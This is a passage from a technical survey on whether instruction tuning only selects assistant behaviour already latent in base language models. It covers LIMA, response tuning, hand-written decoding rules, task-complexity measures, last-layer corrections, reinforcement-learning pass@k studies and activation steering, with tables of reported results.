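URIAL's good results are hard to use as evidence for the format claim because its prompt supplies the format. The prompt separates and labels the turns, introduces an AI assistant and demonstrates the style. The recombination and selection accounts therefore both predict good results from URIAL.

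Bare headings provide much less, and Llama-2-70B scored 3.70 out of 5 for helpfulness with them. But "Query" and "Answer" are words from question-and-answer pages, and a model could also treat them like any other heading with matching text below. The corpus for Anthropic's 2021 models contained filtered web pages, books, Stack Exchange, chat logs and film scripts. The models' responses to the 14 conversations don't show which of these sources taught them to answer.

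## Fine-tuning on little, partial or unrelated data

URIAL supplies its examples with every request, whereas fine-tuning stores their effect in the model's parameters. Researchers can leave out part of the fine-tuning data to see whether the model still behaves like an assistant. They have cut the number of examples, removed the requests, and replaced the answers with poems or chess games. In one experiment, they used three hand-written rules instead of training.

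### LIMA's thousand examples

For *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA 1, whose pretraining web text predates ChatGPT. Of their 1,000 examples, 750 came from web forums and how-to pages. The last column of the table shows the number of examples multiplied by their average length, as a share of the total.

| Source | Examples | Average response, in tokens | Share of response text |
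| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Stack Exchange | 400 | 527 | 31% |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 | 10% |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 | 1% |

About half of the text that the model learned to produce was therefore how-to articles, which were not written as replies. The forum answers were also atypical, because Zhou and colleagues dropped any that were very short or very long, that used the first person, or that referred to other answers. The resulting responses had a fairly uniform assistant style.

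The figure of 1,000 examples slightly understates the training, because the model went through them several times. Zhou and colleagues chose the final version by hand, from between the fifth and tenth pass. They couldn't rely on the usual measure, how well the model predicts unseen text, because its predictions of unseen Stack Exchange text got worse as its answers got better. A model that specialises in one kind of text should predict other kinds less well, but ordinary overfitting would have the same effect.

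People then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of five other assistants. A tie means that neither answer was significantly better.

| Opponent | LIMA wins | Tie | LIMA loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI's DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Google's Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The comparison with Alpaca 65B is the most informative because it has the same base model as LIMA and differs mainly in its tuning data, which consists of 52,000 machine-written examples. The paper's best-known result is that LIMA's answers were as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, but most of those cases were ties.

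Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 answers themselves and found that half were excellent and 12% failed. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, 45% of answers were excellent and 20% failed. The model could hold a conversation, but 15 of its 42 replies in test chats failed. After the researchers added 30 example conversations to the training data, only 1 of 46 replies failed. It is unlikely that 30 examples taught the model to hold a conversation from scratch.

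LIMA was weaker on safety. With 13 refusals among its training examples, it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It gave dosage advice to a user who planned to drug a neighbour's dog.

The main objection to this evidence is that nearly all of it is preferences and the researchers' own grades. *LIMA* reports no standard benchmarks with right and wrong answers, and the researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* shows that preferences can be a poor measure of correctness. It compared a model tuned on the *LIMA* data with one tuned on 1,000 examples of school maths. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the *LIMA*-tuned model's responses to maths questions, even though many of its answers were wrong.

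Zhou and colleagues also compared tuning sets of 2,000 examples on a smaller LLaMA model, with ChatGPT scoring the answers from 1 to 6. Filtered Stack Exchange answers scored highest at 3.83, followed by wikiHow's how-to articles at 3.49 and unfiltered Stack Exchange answers at 3.33. Increasing the filtered set to 32,000 examples did not improve the score, although larger tuning sets do help with some other tasks. The comparison covers only tuning data, so it does not show which pretraining text the base model learned to answer from.

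### Training on answers alone

Each *LIMA* example still pairs a request with its answer, so the model could have learned the link between them from the pairs. Hewitt and colleagues removed that possibility by deleting the instructions and training on the answers alone. Hewitt was studying the effect of poor instructions for another project and tried this as an extreme case, expecting the model to produce nonsense, but it followed instructions.

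This is response tuning. With k responses, it minimises

(1/k) · Σᵢ −log p(responseᵢ | empty string)

The markers for the user's and assistant's turns stay in place during training, but the user's turn is empty. The model learns what good answers look like in general but sees no examples of which answer belongs to which request. Researchers include requests only when they test the model.

Hewitt and colleagues tuned two base models on the *LIMA* data in this way, training each model five times. They chose Llama-2-7B as the stronger model and OLMo-7B-Feb2024 because its developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining. The models always generated the most probable next token. Hewitt and colleagues compared each tuned model with the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on the same data.

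| Model | Win rate, untuned | Win rate, response-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4% | 43.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Feb2024 | 4.7% | 43.7% |

With both win rates fairly close to 50%, the requests in the training data seem to have contributed something, but not much.

The mixture explains this easily. Training on good answers raises the weight of every kind of text c in which such answers are common. If the text in those documents already depends on what comes before it, raising their weight also makes that dependence appear in the model's output, without training for it. This is harder to explain with the construction account, because tuning would have to build a link for which the data contains no examples.

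Hewitt and colleagues tested two less obvious ways the data might still reveal the link. First, the words "user" and "assistant" in the markers could trigger behaviour learned from conversations in earlier training data. When the letters A and B replaced these words, response-tuned Llama-2-7B still won 41.8% of the time. Second, some answers begin by restating the question. An answer that opens with "Here are some common concerns about using tree planting projects to create carbon offsets" is close to a request followed by its answer. The researchers used GPT-4 to find and rewrite 99 such openings among the 1,030 responses. Response-tuned OLMo then won 43.3% of the time, almost the same as before, although the five runs varied more.

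### Ranking the right answer first

If base models already link requests to answers, there should be some sign of it before tuning. Hewitt and colleagues looked for one by taking two instructions at random, each with its own response, and checking whether

p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction)

where response′ is a good answer to the *other* instruction. A model that ignored the instruction would pass half the time, because the two pairs come from the same data and neither response has an advantage on average.

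| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| OLMo-7B-Feb2024 | 74.5% | 74.3% |

Tuning did not improve the ranking at all. This suggests that a model can have learned the link between requests and responses and still not answer, because it gives the right response a higher probability than the wrong one but gives some other text, such as another request, a higher probability than either. Tuning then only has to make good responses as a group more probable than that other text.

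The percentages are hard to interpret on their own, partly because a long text has a lower probability than a short one, other things being equal. A brief answer to the wrong question can therefore have a higher probability than a long answer to the right one, which makes the models look worse than they are. Askell and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each answer's probability with and without the request.

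The other problem is that the test is too easy. A response to a random other instruction is nearly always about a different subject, so a model could pass by assigning higher probability to text on the same subject as the instruction. A harder test would compare a recipe for tiramisu with a history of tiramisu as responses to a request for the recipe. The results show that base models associate requests with relevant text, but not that they associate them with text that fulfils the request.

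### Poems, sums and chess games

Response tuning still teaches a model what a good answer looks like. To test whether this is necessary, Hewitt and colleagues tuned the same two models on pairs from a single narrow task. The outputs in these pairs would be bad answers to most requests. The table gives win rates against the models tuned on *LIMA*.

| Tuning data | Input | Output | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
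| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Code | A short request for a program | Python code | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Mathematics | A school word problem | A worked solution | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poetry | "Write a poem called" and a title | The poem | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | "Recipe for" and a dish | Ingredients and method | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess | Two players' ratings | The moves of a game | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

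When asked how the US states got their names, the model tuned on poetry answered in prose that most names come from geographical features or early settlers. The model tuned on recipes began with a hyphen, as its training recipes did, and then listed states with the origins of their names. The model tuned on mathematics also answered in prose, but it included Georgia ("after the King of Georgia") among the names taken from Native American tribes.

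The mathematics model still often ended its replies with four hash signs and a number, the notation its training solutions use for a final result. The more a request resembled a school maths problem, the more closely the reply followed the training format. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that developers should test a model tuned for one task as thoroughly as a general chatbot, because it may act as one.

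The chess-tuned models were an exception, answering almost everything with the moves of a game, and their win rates stayed close to those of the untuned models. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because chess openings are so predictable. Most games start with one of a few moves, such as "1. e4", so training can make those tokens overwhelmingly likely after any input. Once the model has written "1. e4", the most sensible continuation is the rest of a chess game. Poems and solutions begin in many ways, so the request has more influence over the first few words. Recipes also begin alike, with a hyphen, but a hyphen can start almost any list.

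A second difference between the chess data and the other four datasets may matter as much. In the other four, the input asks for or names something and the output supplies it. Such examples are much more likely in text where requests are fulfilled than in, say, a list of requests, so tuning on them gives more weight to the first kind of text. A pair of chess ratings followed by moves gives more weight only to chess databases. Tuning on ordinary requests whose answers all start with the same few words would help to separate the two explanations, since only the first predicts that this tuning would fail.

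This also means the data are not completely unrelated. The narrow tasks are a poor guide to what most answers should look like, but they do show a model that the second turn responds to the first and then ends. Response tuning, by contrast, shows a model good answers and where they end, but never a request.

### Three rules in place of training

The third experiment has no training examples and changes no parameters. Hewitt and colleagues reasoned that if so many kinds of tuning turn a base model into something like an assistant, the necessary change may be simple. The 77.7% token agreement that Lin and colleagues measured does not settle whether it is. A weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but it could still be very hard to say which of the remaining moves to change.

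Hewitt and colleagues therefore wrote the change by hand. For each possible next token w after the text x, they multiplied the base model's probability by that of a tiny rule-based model:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rules give each token a score r, and p_rules is proportional to eʳ. A score of 1 therefore multiplies a token's probability by about 2.7 before rescaling, and a score of −4 divides it by about 55. There are three rules:

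1. End the answer. The score of the token that ends the text rises steadily from 0 at the start of the response to 15 after 250 tokens. Halfway through, this multiplies the token's probability by about 1,800.
2. Change the probability of 15 tokens by a fixed amount everywhere. The rule lowers the opening angle bracket, which base models use to repeat the template's markers, by 4. It lowers "I" by 5 and "should" by 6. Line breaks, exclamation marks and symbols for lists and headings gain 1.
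3. Avoid repetition. Every token already used in the response loses 1.5, which divides its probability by about 4.5.

With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version, roughly as often as after tuning on mathematics or poetry.

| Rules applied | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.4% |
| All three | 24.4% |
| All except ending the answer | 10.4% |
| All except avoiding repetition | 14.3% |
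| All except the 15 token changes | 16.3% |

According to Hewitt and colleagues, each rule corrects a fault in how base models respond. The models run on because the end-of-text token seldom becomes the most probable token soon enough. They copy the template, or fall back on stock phrases such as "I don't know". They also tend to write a reasonable first sentence and then variations on it, which the repetition penalty discourages.

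The rules depend only on the token itself and the response so far, not on the request, so whatever makes the answer fit the question must come from the base model. This is stronger evidence for the mapping claim than tuning provides, because without tuning the model had no chance to learn the link between questions and answers after pretraining.

This result doesn't show that three rules make a good assistant. The rule-based model lost about three out of four comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about a thousand examples, which was itself far from the best assistants of its time. Hewitt and colleagues print three of the rule-based model's responses, not selected for quality, and consider only one, an explanation of kickball, to be a good answer. When asked how the states got their names, the model wrote about the size and population of the United States and its first European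 settlers. The ranking test could not detect this kind of failure, in which the text is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question.

It also does not show that tuning works by learning such rules, and Hewitt and colleagues think tuning probably does not. They adjusted the rules by hand while watching how the model failed, so the rules contain some human knowledge of what an assistant's answer should look like.

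### Response tuning on other models

In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) concurrently tested response tuning on four other base models and three sets of responses. Three students rated each reply to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions as excellent, sufficient or not acceptable. The table shows results for the *LIMA* responses. Its last column gives the length-controlled win rate of response tuning against instruction tuning, with GPT-4 as judge.

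| Base model | Excellent, untuned | Excellent, response-tuned | Excellent, instruction-tuned | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 82% | 91% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6% | 87% | 91% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4% | 94% | 95% | 46% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1% | 76% | 84% | 40% |

The human ratings help to interpret the win rate near 40%, because GPT-4 had no option to declare a tie. When the students compared the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, they rated 82% of the pairs as ties, preferring the instruction-tuned answer in 13% and the response-tuned answer in 5%. An and colleagues found that where instruction tuning did better, its answers often had a more suitable format for the request. Requests in the training data may therefore mainly teach a model which of several answer formats to use.

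They also mixed 100 to 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary responses, again without any requests, so the training data never paired a refusal with a harmful request. The tuned models still refused far more harmful requests than models trained without the refusals, and their rate of refusing harmless requests stayed acceptable. The refusals did contain some clues because they included reasons, such as one refusal's statement that the assistant cannot give instructions on how to commit a crime. But the model still had to recognise that a new request was of the kind described.

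An and colleagues acknowledge that the developers of these four models have not published their pretraining data, which might contain conversations in a similar template. They argue that it can't contain many, since the untuned models answer so badly. This argument is weak, because an unfamiliar template can hide the effects of such training, as it did in the Qwen2.5 maths models. Their test on an OLMo 7B model is more useful, because that model's pretraining data is public. Response tuning won 37% of comparisons with instruction tuning, and the response-tuned model refused 68% of harmful requests in one test, compared with 97% after instruction tuning. The main result therefore holds on this model, but the effect on refusals is clearly weaker.

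An and colleagues also tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 passages from news articles, none of which answered a question. GPT-4o had first rewritten the passages in "a friendly and conversational assistant style", so the data still contained an assistant's manner. On a five-point scale, GPT-4 rated the tuned model's helpfulness at 3.20, compared with 2.01 for the untuned model and 3.80 after response tuning on *LIMA*. The tuned model explained how to make an omelette in a short paragraph much like a news item.

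### Web pages that a chatbot finished

Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, separated the effect of a chatbot's manner from that of web text more clearly. They took 80,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public web corpus, and cut each at a random point in its middle half. They then trained the model to respond to the first part with the second. In one version the second part was the original text, and in the others a chatbot wrote it. The scores are from MT-Bench, out of 10.

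| Source of the second part | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tuning | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| The original web page | 3.82 | 3.57 |
| Llama-2-7B's chat version | 4.59 | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.93 | not reported |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.12 | 7.29 |
| Developer's own tuned version | 6.27 | 6.84 |

Fine-tuning on a chatbot's endings for the pages helped a lot, while fine-tuning on the original endings did not help. Mistral scored higher with the chatbot's endings than with its developer's own tuning, and as few as 1,000 documents with GPT-4's endings brought its score to 6.28. The difference between the two kinds of endings fits the mixture calculation, in which only distinctive examples shift the weights much.

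Dialogue hidden in the training text does not seem to explain the gain. GPT-4o found dialogue in 8.3% of a sample of GPT-4's endings and in 13.4% of the originals, which had produced no gain. Removing the passages that looked like instructions or dialogue changed Mistral's score only from 6.28 to 6.26. GPT-4 had sometimes summarised a page or guessed what a user wanted instead of continuing the text, but removing about 7,000 such cases from the full set left the score at 7.31.

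The data is non-instructional, as the title says, but it still contains assistant behaviour. A chatbot's habits of explanation, structure and completeness show in any text it writes, and may be what identifies the assistant's part of the mixture. Xie, Syu and Lee concede that they don't know how the method works, and that higher scores may partly reflect imitation of a style that the judge rates highly. Endings written by Claude models also raised Mistral's score, to between 6.45 and 6.87, so GPT-4's bias towards its own family's writing can't be the whole explanation.

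A model trained this way can give answers that a judge prefers and still follow precise instructions poorly. Xie, Syu and Lee tuned Llama-3-8B on 300,000 documents completed by GPT-4o mini and compared it with Meta's own tuned version on two tests. On Arena Hard, where a judge model compares answers to difficult questions from users, the new model had a win rate of 33.3%, against 20.6% for Meta's version. On IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys exact requirements such as using more than 400 words, the new model scored 36.0% and Meta's version 76.1%.

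In one of their examples, the prompt was a line asking for the cause of an error in a remote login program. The untuned Llama-3-8B went on to describe a server running Ubuntu and a user who could not log in, then repeated a sentence until it reached the length limit. After tuning, it listed possible causes and ways to check them. The untuned reply reads like the rest of a forum question. A forum thread may well contain the answer further down, but the most likely text after a single opening line is more detail from the same poster. So if the model did learn how to answer questions from forums, it also learned a strong tendency to continue them.

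### Newer models and the source of the link

The base models in these experiments were released in 2023 and 2024. Repeating the experiments on newer models would reveal less about the effect of human-written text, because many of those were trained on instructions during mid-training.

A recent result is consistent with the selection claim, though it comes from ordinary instruction tuning. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested whether OLMo 2 models can keep track of where things are in a story. Instruction tuning raised accuracy on open questions about this by up to 52.4 percentage points. It did not improve accuracy on an implicit test of the same skill, and the smallest model fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Tuning apparently made the models better at expressing in an answer what they could already track. However, OLMo 2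 models were already trained on instruction data during mid-training.

None of these studies changes the pretraining corpus. Hewitt and colleagues obtained similar results from two base models by different developers, but both had learned from broad web text that included forums as well as how-to pages. An and colleagues suggest that models learn how responses depend on instructions by training on question-and-answer threads, such as those on Stack Exchange. Their results fit that suggestion, but would fit equally well if the models had learned this from recipes and encyclopedia articles.

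## What tuning adds beyond selection

Tuning on a thousand forum answers, or a few hundred poems, can make a base model reply like an assistant. Developers still tune their models on far more data, which probably does more than select the same behaviour. Researchers have tried to measure what else tuning contributes by examining how much information it has to supply, how much of its effect fits into a network's last layer, and which abilities keep improving as the data grows.

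### The shortest program that does the job

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* treats tuning as a computer program and measures its length in bits. A task T consists of inputs, such as school maths problems, and a rule for scoring the outputs. Its complexity at performance level δ is the length of the shortest program P whose average score is at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

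A program that solved written maths problems entirely by itself would presumably be very long, because it would have to contain a working knowledge of English. If it can call on a pretrained model with parameters θ, it can leave all of that out:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, many tasks with a high C(T_δ) have a low C(T_δ | θ). There is no natural length below which a program counts as superficial, so the researchers report the whole trade-off between length and score.

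No method can compute these minimum lengths exactly, so the researchers built many programs and recorded the shortest one that reached each score, which gives an upper bound on the minimum. Some programs contain a prompt. Others contain training examples and the code to tune the model on them, and the longest contain newly trained parameters. The model compresses the prompts and examples, so text that it already assigns a high probability takes very few bits. Standard software libraries don't count towards a program's length.

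The models were SmolLM3 3B and two sizes of Olmo 3, taken from the end of main pretraining, before the mid-training in which Olmo 3 received instruction data. Without adaptation, they solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The models needed slightly more than ten million bits (1.25 megabytes) to reach their best scores, not just good ones, on IFEval, which tests how well they follow precise instructions.

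Most of that half kilobyte is probably code. The script that runs a prompt takes up 3,704 bits by itself. If the maths program used this script, as most of the shortest programs did, its prompt took up only about 650 bits, or 82 bytes.

The researchers also compared different stages of training. Starting from random parameters, no program got Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on maths. After pretraining, good scores were within reach, but the best ones took long programs:

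| Model and test | Best score after pretraining | Program length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B, maths | 67.6% | 0.6 megabytes |
| Olmo 3 7B, precise instructions | 68.5% | 3 megabytes |
| SmolLM3, maths | 58.4% | 6 gigabytes |

After the developers' own post-training, a program longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved the score further, and the researchers conclude that high performance now takes a program of less than a kilobyte. On this account, post-training makes it easy to reach skills that pretraining has already made reachable. But post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score, from 58.4% to 82.8% on maths and from 49.6% to 70.5% on precise instructions.

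The drop in program length is partly due to the choice of tests, because both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, as the researchers point out. A six-gigabyte program is also about as large as SmolLM3 itself, which has three billion parameters at 16 bits each, so it amounts to a complete replacement for the model. It is hard to call a skill latent if bringing it out takes as much information as the whole network.

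A more basic problem is that the measure ignores running time. The code for learning chess by self-play is short, but producing a strong player with it takes an enormous amount of computation, and nobody would say the skill was latent in the code. A short program that tunes a model could likewise give it new skills. Prompts avoid this objection because they change no parameters. The shortest programs are prompts, so they are the best evidence here that much of the models' school maths was latent before tuning.

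### What fits into the last layer

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* separates the effects of tuning by where in the network they arise. A language model first turns the text so far, x, into a long list of numbers f(x). Its last layer, a matrix W, then turns these numbers into a score for every possible next token:

scores = W · f(x)

The researchers kept the base model's f and trained only a correction ΔW to the last layer, to bring the model's token probabilities as close as possible to those of the tuned version. The corrected model can choose different words, but it still processes the context exactly as the base model does. They call whatever the correction captures *superficial knowledge*. The table shows the share of the tuned version's improvement over the base model that the correction alone achieved, calculated from the scores they report.

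| Base model | School maths | True and informative answers | Avoiding toxic text | Not helping with harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2-13B | 62% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 25% | 74% | 100% | 93% |
| Qwen 3B | 38% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

One of their examples shows what tuning adds in mathematics beyond the corrected last layer. A customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base Llama 2 model just added the three prices. With the corrected last layer, it worked step by step and got the correct subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but gave the total as $894. The tuned model gave the correct total, $694. In another example, the corrected model did not account for a runner training three times a week. The researchers suggest that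 what tuning still adds is reasoning and the ability to combine information from the context.

The last layer is a debatable boundary between selection and deep knowledge. It contains about 131 million parameters in Llama-2-7B, and the researchers trained the correction on questions from the same four sources as the test questions, so it may have learned more than style. A small change in an earlier layer could also switch the model to another kind of text, and this method would count the result as deep knowledge even though it is selection. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* makes a similar objection, and adds that training only the last layer of Olmo 3 7B gave programs that were neither short nor accurate. The shares in the table are therefore a rough guide to which behaviours are easy to change, not the exact proportion of tuning that is selection.

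### More examples, better mathematics

If tuning only selected a format, its benefits should run out quickly. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* tested this by tuning Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on increasing amounts of data and scoring them on tests with checkable answers. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

P = a · D^(1/b)

where a and b depend on the model and task. Ten times as much data multiplies accuracy by 10^(1/b), which gives these increases for Llama-3-8B:

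| Task | b | Relative gain from ten times the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School maths | 7.7 | 35% |
| Questions that combine two facts | 7.8 | 34% |
| Precise instructions, demanding training examples | 11.9 | 21% |
| Precise instructions, ordinary training examples | 21.1 | 12% |
| Programming | 23.4 | 10% |

For school maths, the fitted curve gives an accuracy of about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after all 7,500. Models that started out better stayed better as the data grew, so pretraining still mattered.

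The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Layout mistakes mostly disappeared within the first 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a similar division in a small OLMo 2 model, where a minimal set of examples was enough to teach the form of a solution and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

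This is good evidence that a handful of examples is not enough for every task, but weaker evidence that the extra examples taught something new. All the tests were run without worked examples in the prompt, so they don't show how much of the improvement a better prompt could have produced. Programming gained no more from extra data than ordinary instruction following did, which doesn't fit a simple division between style, which stops improving with more data, and reasoning, which keeps improving. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* suggests that a high score may always take more information than a good one. In its experiments, a program the size of a single image file got Olmo 3 32B to 78.4% on school maths, but even the largest programs did not improve much on that.

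### Reinforcement learning and the base model's reach

In these tuning experiments, the solutions came from outside the model. In reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, a model makes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If none of its attempts at a problem succeed, it is not obvious how the model could learn to solve that problem this way.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training by their pass@k, the share of problems they solve at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then for that problem

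pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

With one attempt per problem, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every maths test. In one comparison of 32-billion-parameter models, the base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. On a set of competition problems, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model did not. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. A model tuned on solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, stayed well above its base at every number of attempts, so imitating a teacher can add abilities where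 reinforcement learning apparently did not. However, most of the base models were from the Qwen2.5 family, which had already been trained on instruction data.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They argue that pass@256 falls because the model keeps training on problems it can already solve, whether or not it also learns to solve new ones. In a typical set-up, the model attempts each training problem eight times. If even one attempt succeeds, its chance of solving the problem on each attempt is probably around 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it does narrow the range of solutions the model tries, so the model can no longer solve some other problems. These losses hide the gains on problems it has newly learned to solve.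 Chen and colleagues followed problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had never solved in 256 attempts, and found that a fair number became solvable early in training. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on difficult tests.

The gains are real but small. A refined version of their method raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while a standard method lowered it to 46.7%. That gain is three of the competition's 30 problems, and the gain on the other three tests was at most 0.4 points. Some problems counted as "never solved" may also be ones the model can occasionally solve, since a problem with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts.

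Two other experiments from 2026 suggest that reinforcement learning mainly makes better use of what a model can already do. In *Select and Improve*, researchers first taught small models to solve artificial problems by reasoning forwards, backwards or both ways. Reinforcement learning extended each model's method to longer problems, but accuracy levelled off at about 60% for the forwards model and 50% for the backwards one. The model that knew both methods learned which to use for each type of problem. No model invented a method it lacked, as the mixture calculation would suggest for a component with zero weight.

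The other experiment tested how many of a model's choices have to change. Reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This raised accuracy to 18.4%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised it to 13.2% on its own. That word contains no mathematics, so about a third of the gain looks like selection. The later choices are harder to classify, because they came from the trained model and simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce their benefit.

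*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. Nearly all the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or being right more consistently. Solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. Gains in pass@k were larger in experiments on models pretrained from scratch, but only on tasks slightly harder than those in pretraining.

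So far, reinforcement learning seems mostly to make rare successes common. It may also produce a small number of new solutions, but this is disputed. These studies used models of at most 32 billion parameters and much less training than frontier developers use, so they don't settle Lambert's objection, which is about the heaviest training.

### How latent each kind of behaviour is

Format and style are the parts of assistant behaviour most latent in the base model. The probabilities of the tuned Llama 2 model and its base differ most in the first ten or so tokens of an answer, and the last-layer correction removes nearly all of that difference. Even reinforcement learning on mathematics changes format first. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 assistant and counted an answer as correct only if it was in a required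 wrapper. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, mainly because the model used the wrapper in 53% of its outputs, up from 9%. Strengthening a few formatting features in the model's internal activity, without this training, had the same effect. Accuracy regardless of format did not clearly improve until after 2,000 more training steps, when it rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

Refusal and a harmless tone are nearly as easy to bring out, but the examples have to show them. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* reports that the base Llama-2-7B gave a maximally harmful answer to 66% of harmful requests. The URIAL prompt, in which one of three examples is a refusal, reduced this to 7%. Tuning on the *LIMA* data, which contains few refusals, raised it to 84%, presumably because the model had become more helpful to everyone. For Llama 2's chat version, further tuning raised the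 rate from 0% to 96%, and a version of the last-layer correction, saved before that tuning, lowered it to 8%. Refusal is probably latent in the base model, since such small changes can switch it on and off.

Base models' capacity for multi-step reasoning is partly latent, but teaching them an assistant's manner does not bring it out. After tuning on the *LIMA* data, Llama-3-8B solved 14.7% of school maths problems, compared with 46.5% after tuning on 1,000 maths examples. The short programs and the repeated attempts show that base models can often find a solution, but not reliably. Their reliability improves gradually with more data and training. For the hardest problems, a success rate of one in several hundred is latent ability only in a technical sense, since a user would almost never see it.

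Of the things tuning can add, new knowledge is the least latent in the base model, because no prompt can bring out a fact that was never in the corpus. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* describes a test of Llama-3-8B on 100 news events from after its training data ends. Some questions were direct, and others needed a second step, such as naming the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023. The base model got 12% of the two-step questions right before tuning on the events and 37% afterwards. A copy first trained on two-step questions about older facts went from 27% to 55%, and reached 71% when the prompt stated the event. Tuning can therefore add facts, and training in reasoning helps a model use them. However, the copy trained in reasoning got 32% of the direct questions right before it was given any of the news, so some answers must have been guessable or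 already learned in pretraining.

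## Signs of an assistant inside untuned networks

In the prompting and tuning experiments, researchers use a model's answers to infer what it had already learned. Researchers have also examined networks' internal activity directly and found that untuned models distinguish helpful professionals from other kinds of speaker. But the usual methods compare different speakers in the same situations, so they reveal more about the speakers than about how a model learned to answer questions.

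### Directions and steering

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each list is a point in the network's *activation space*. A *direction* in that space is a set of fixed amounts, one to add to each number.

To find the direction for a trait, researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that do not, average the activity over each set, and subtract:

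v = (mean activity with the trait) − (mean activity without it)

Suppose a layer has only two numbers per token, which average (3, 1) for polite responses and (1, 1) for rude ones. Subtracting the rude averages from the polite ones gives the politeness direction, (2, 0). The second number cancels out because its average is the same in both sets.

*Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to the activity h while the model writes:

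h ← h + c · v

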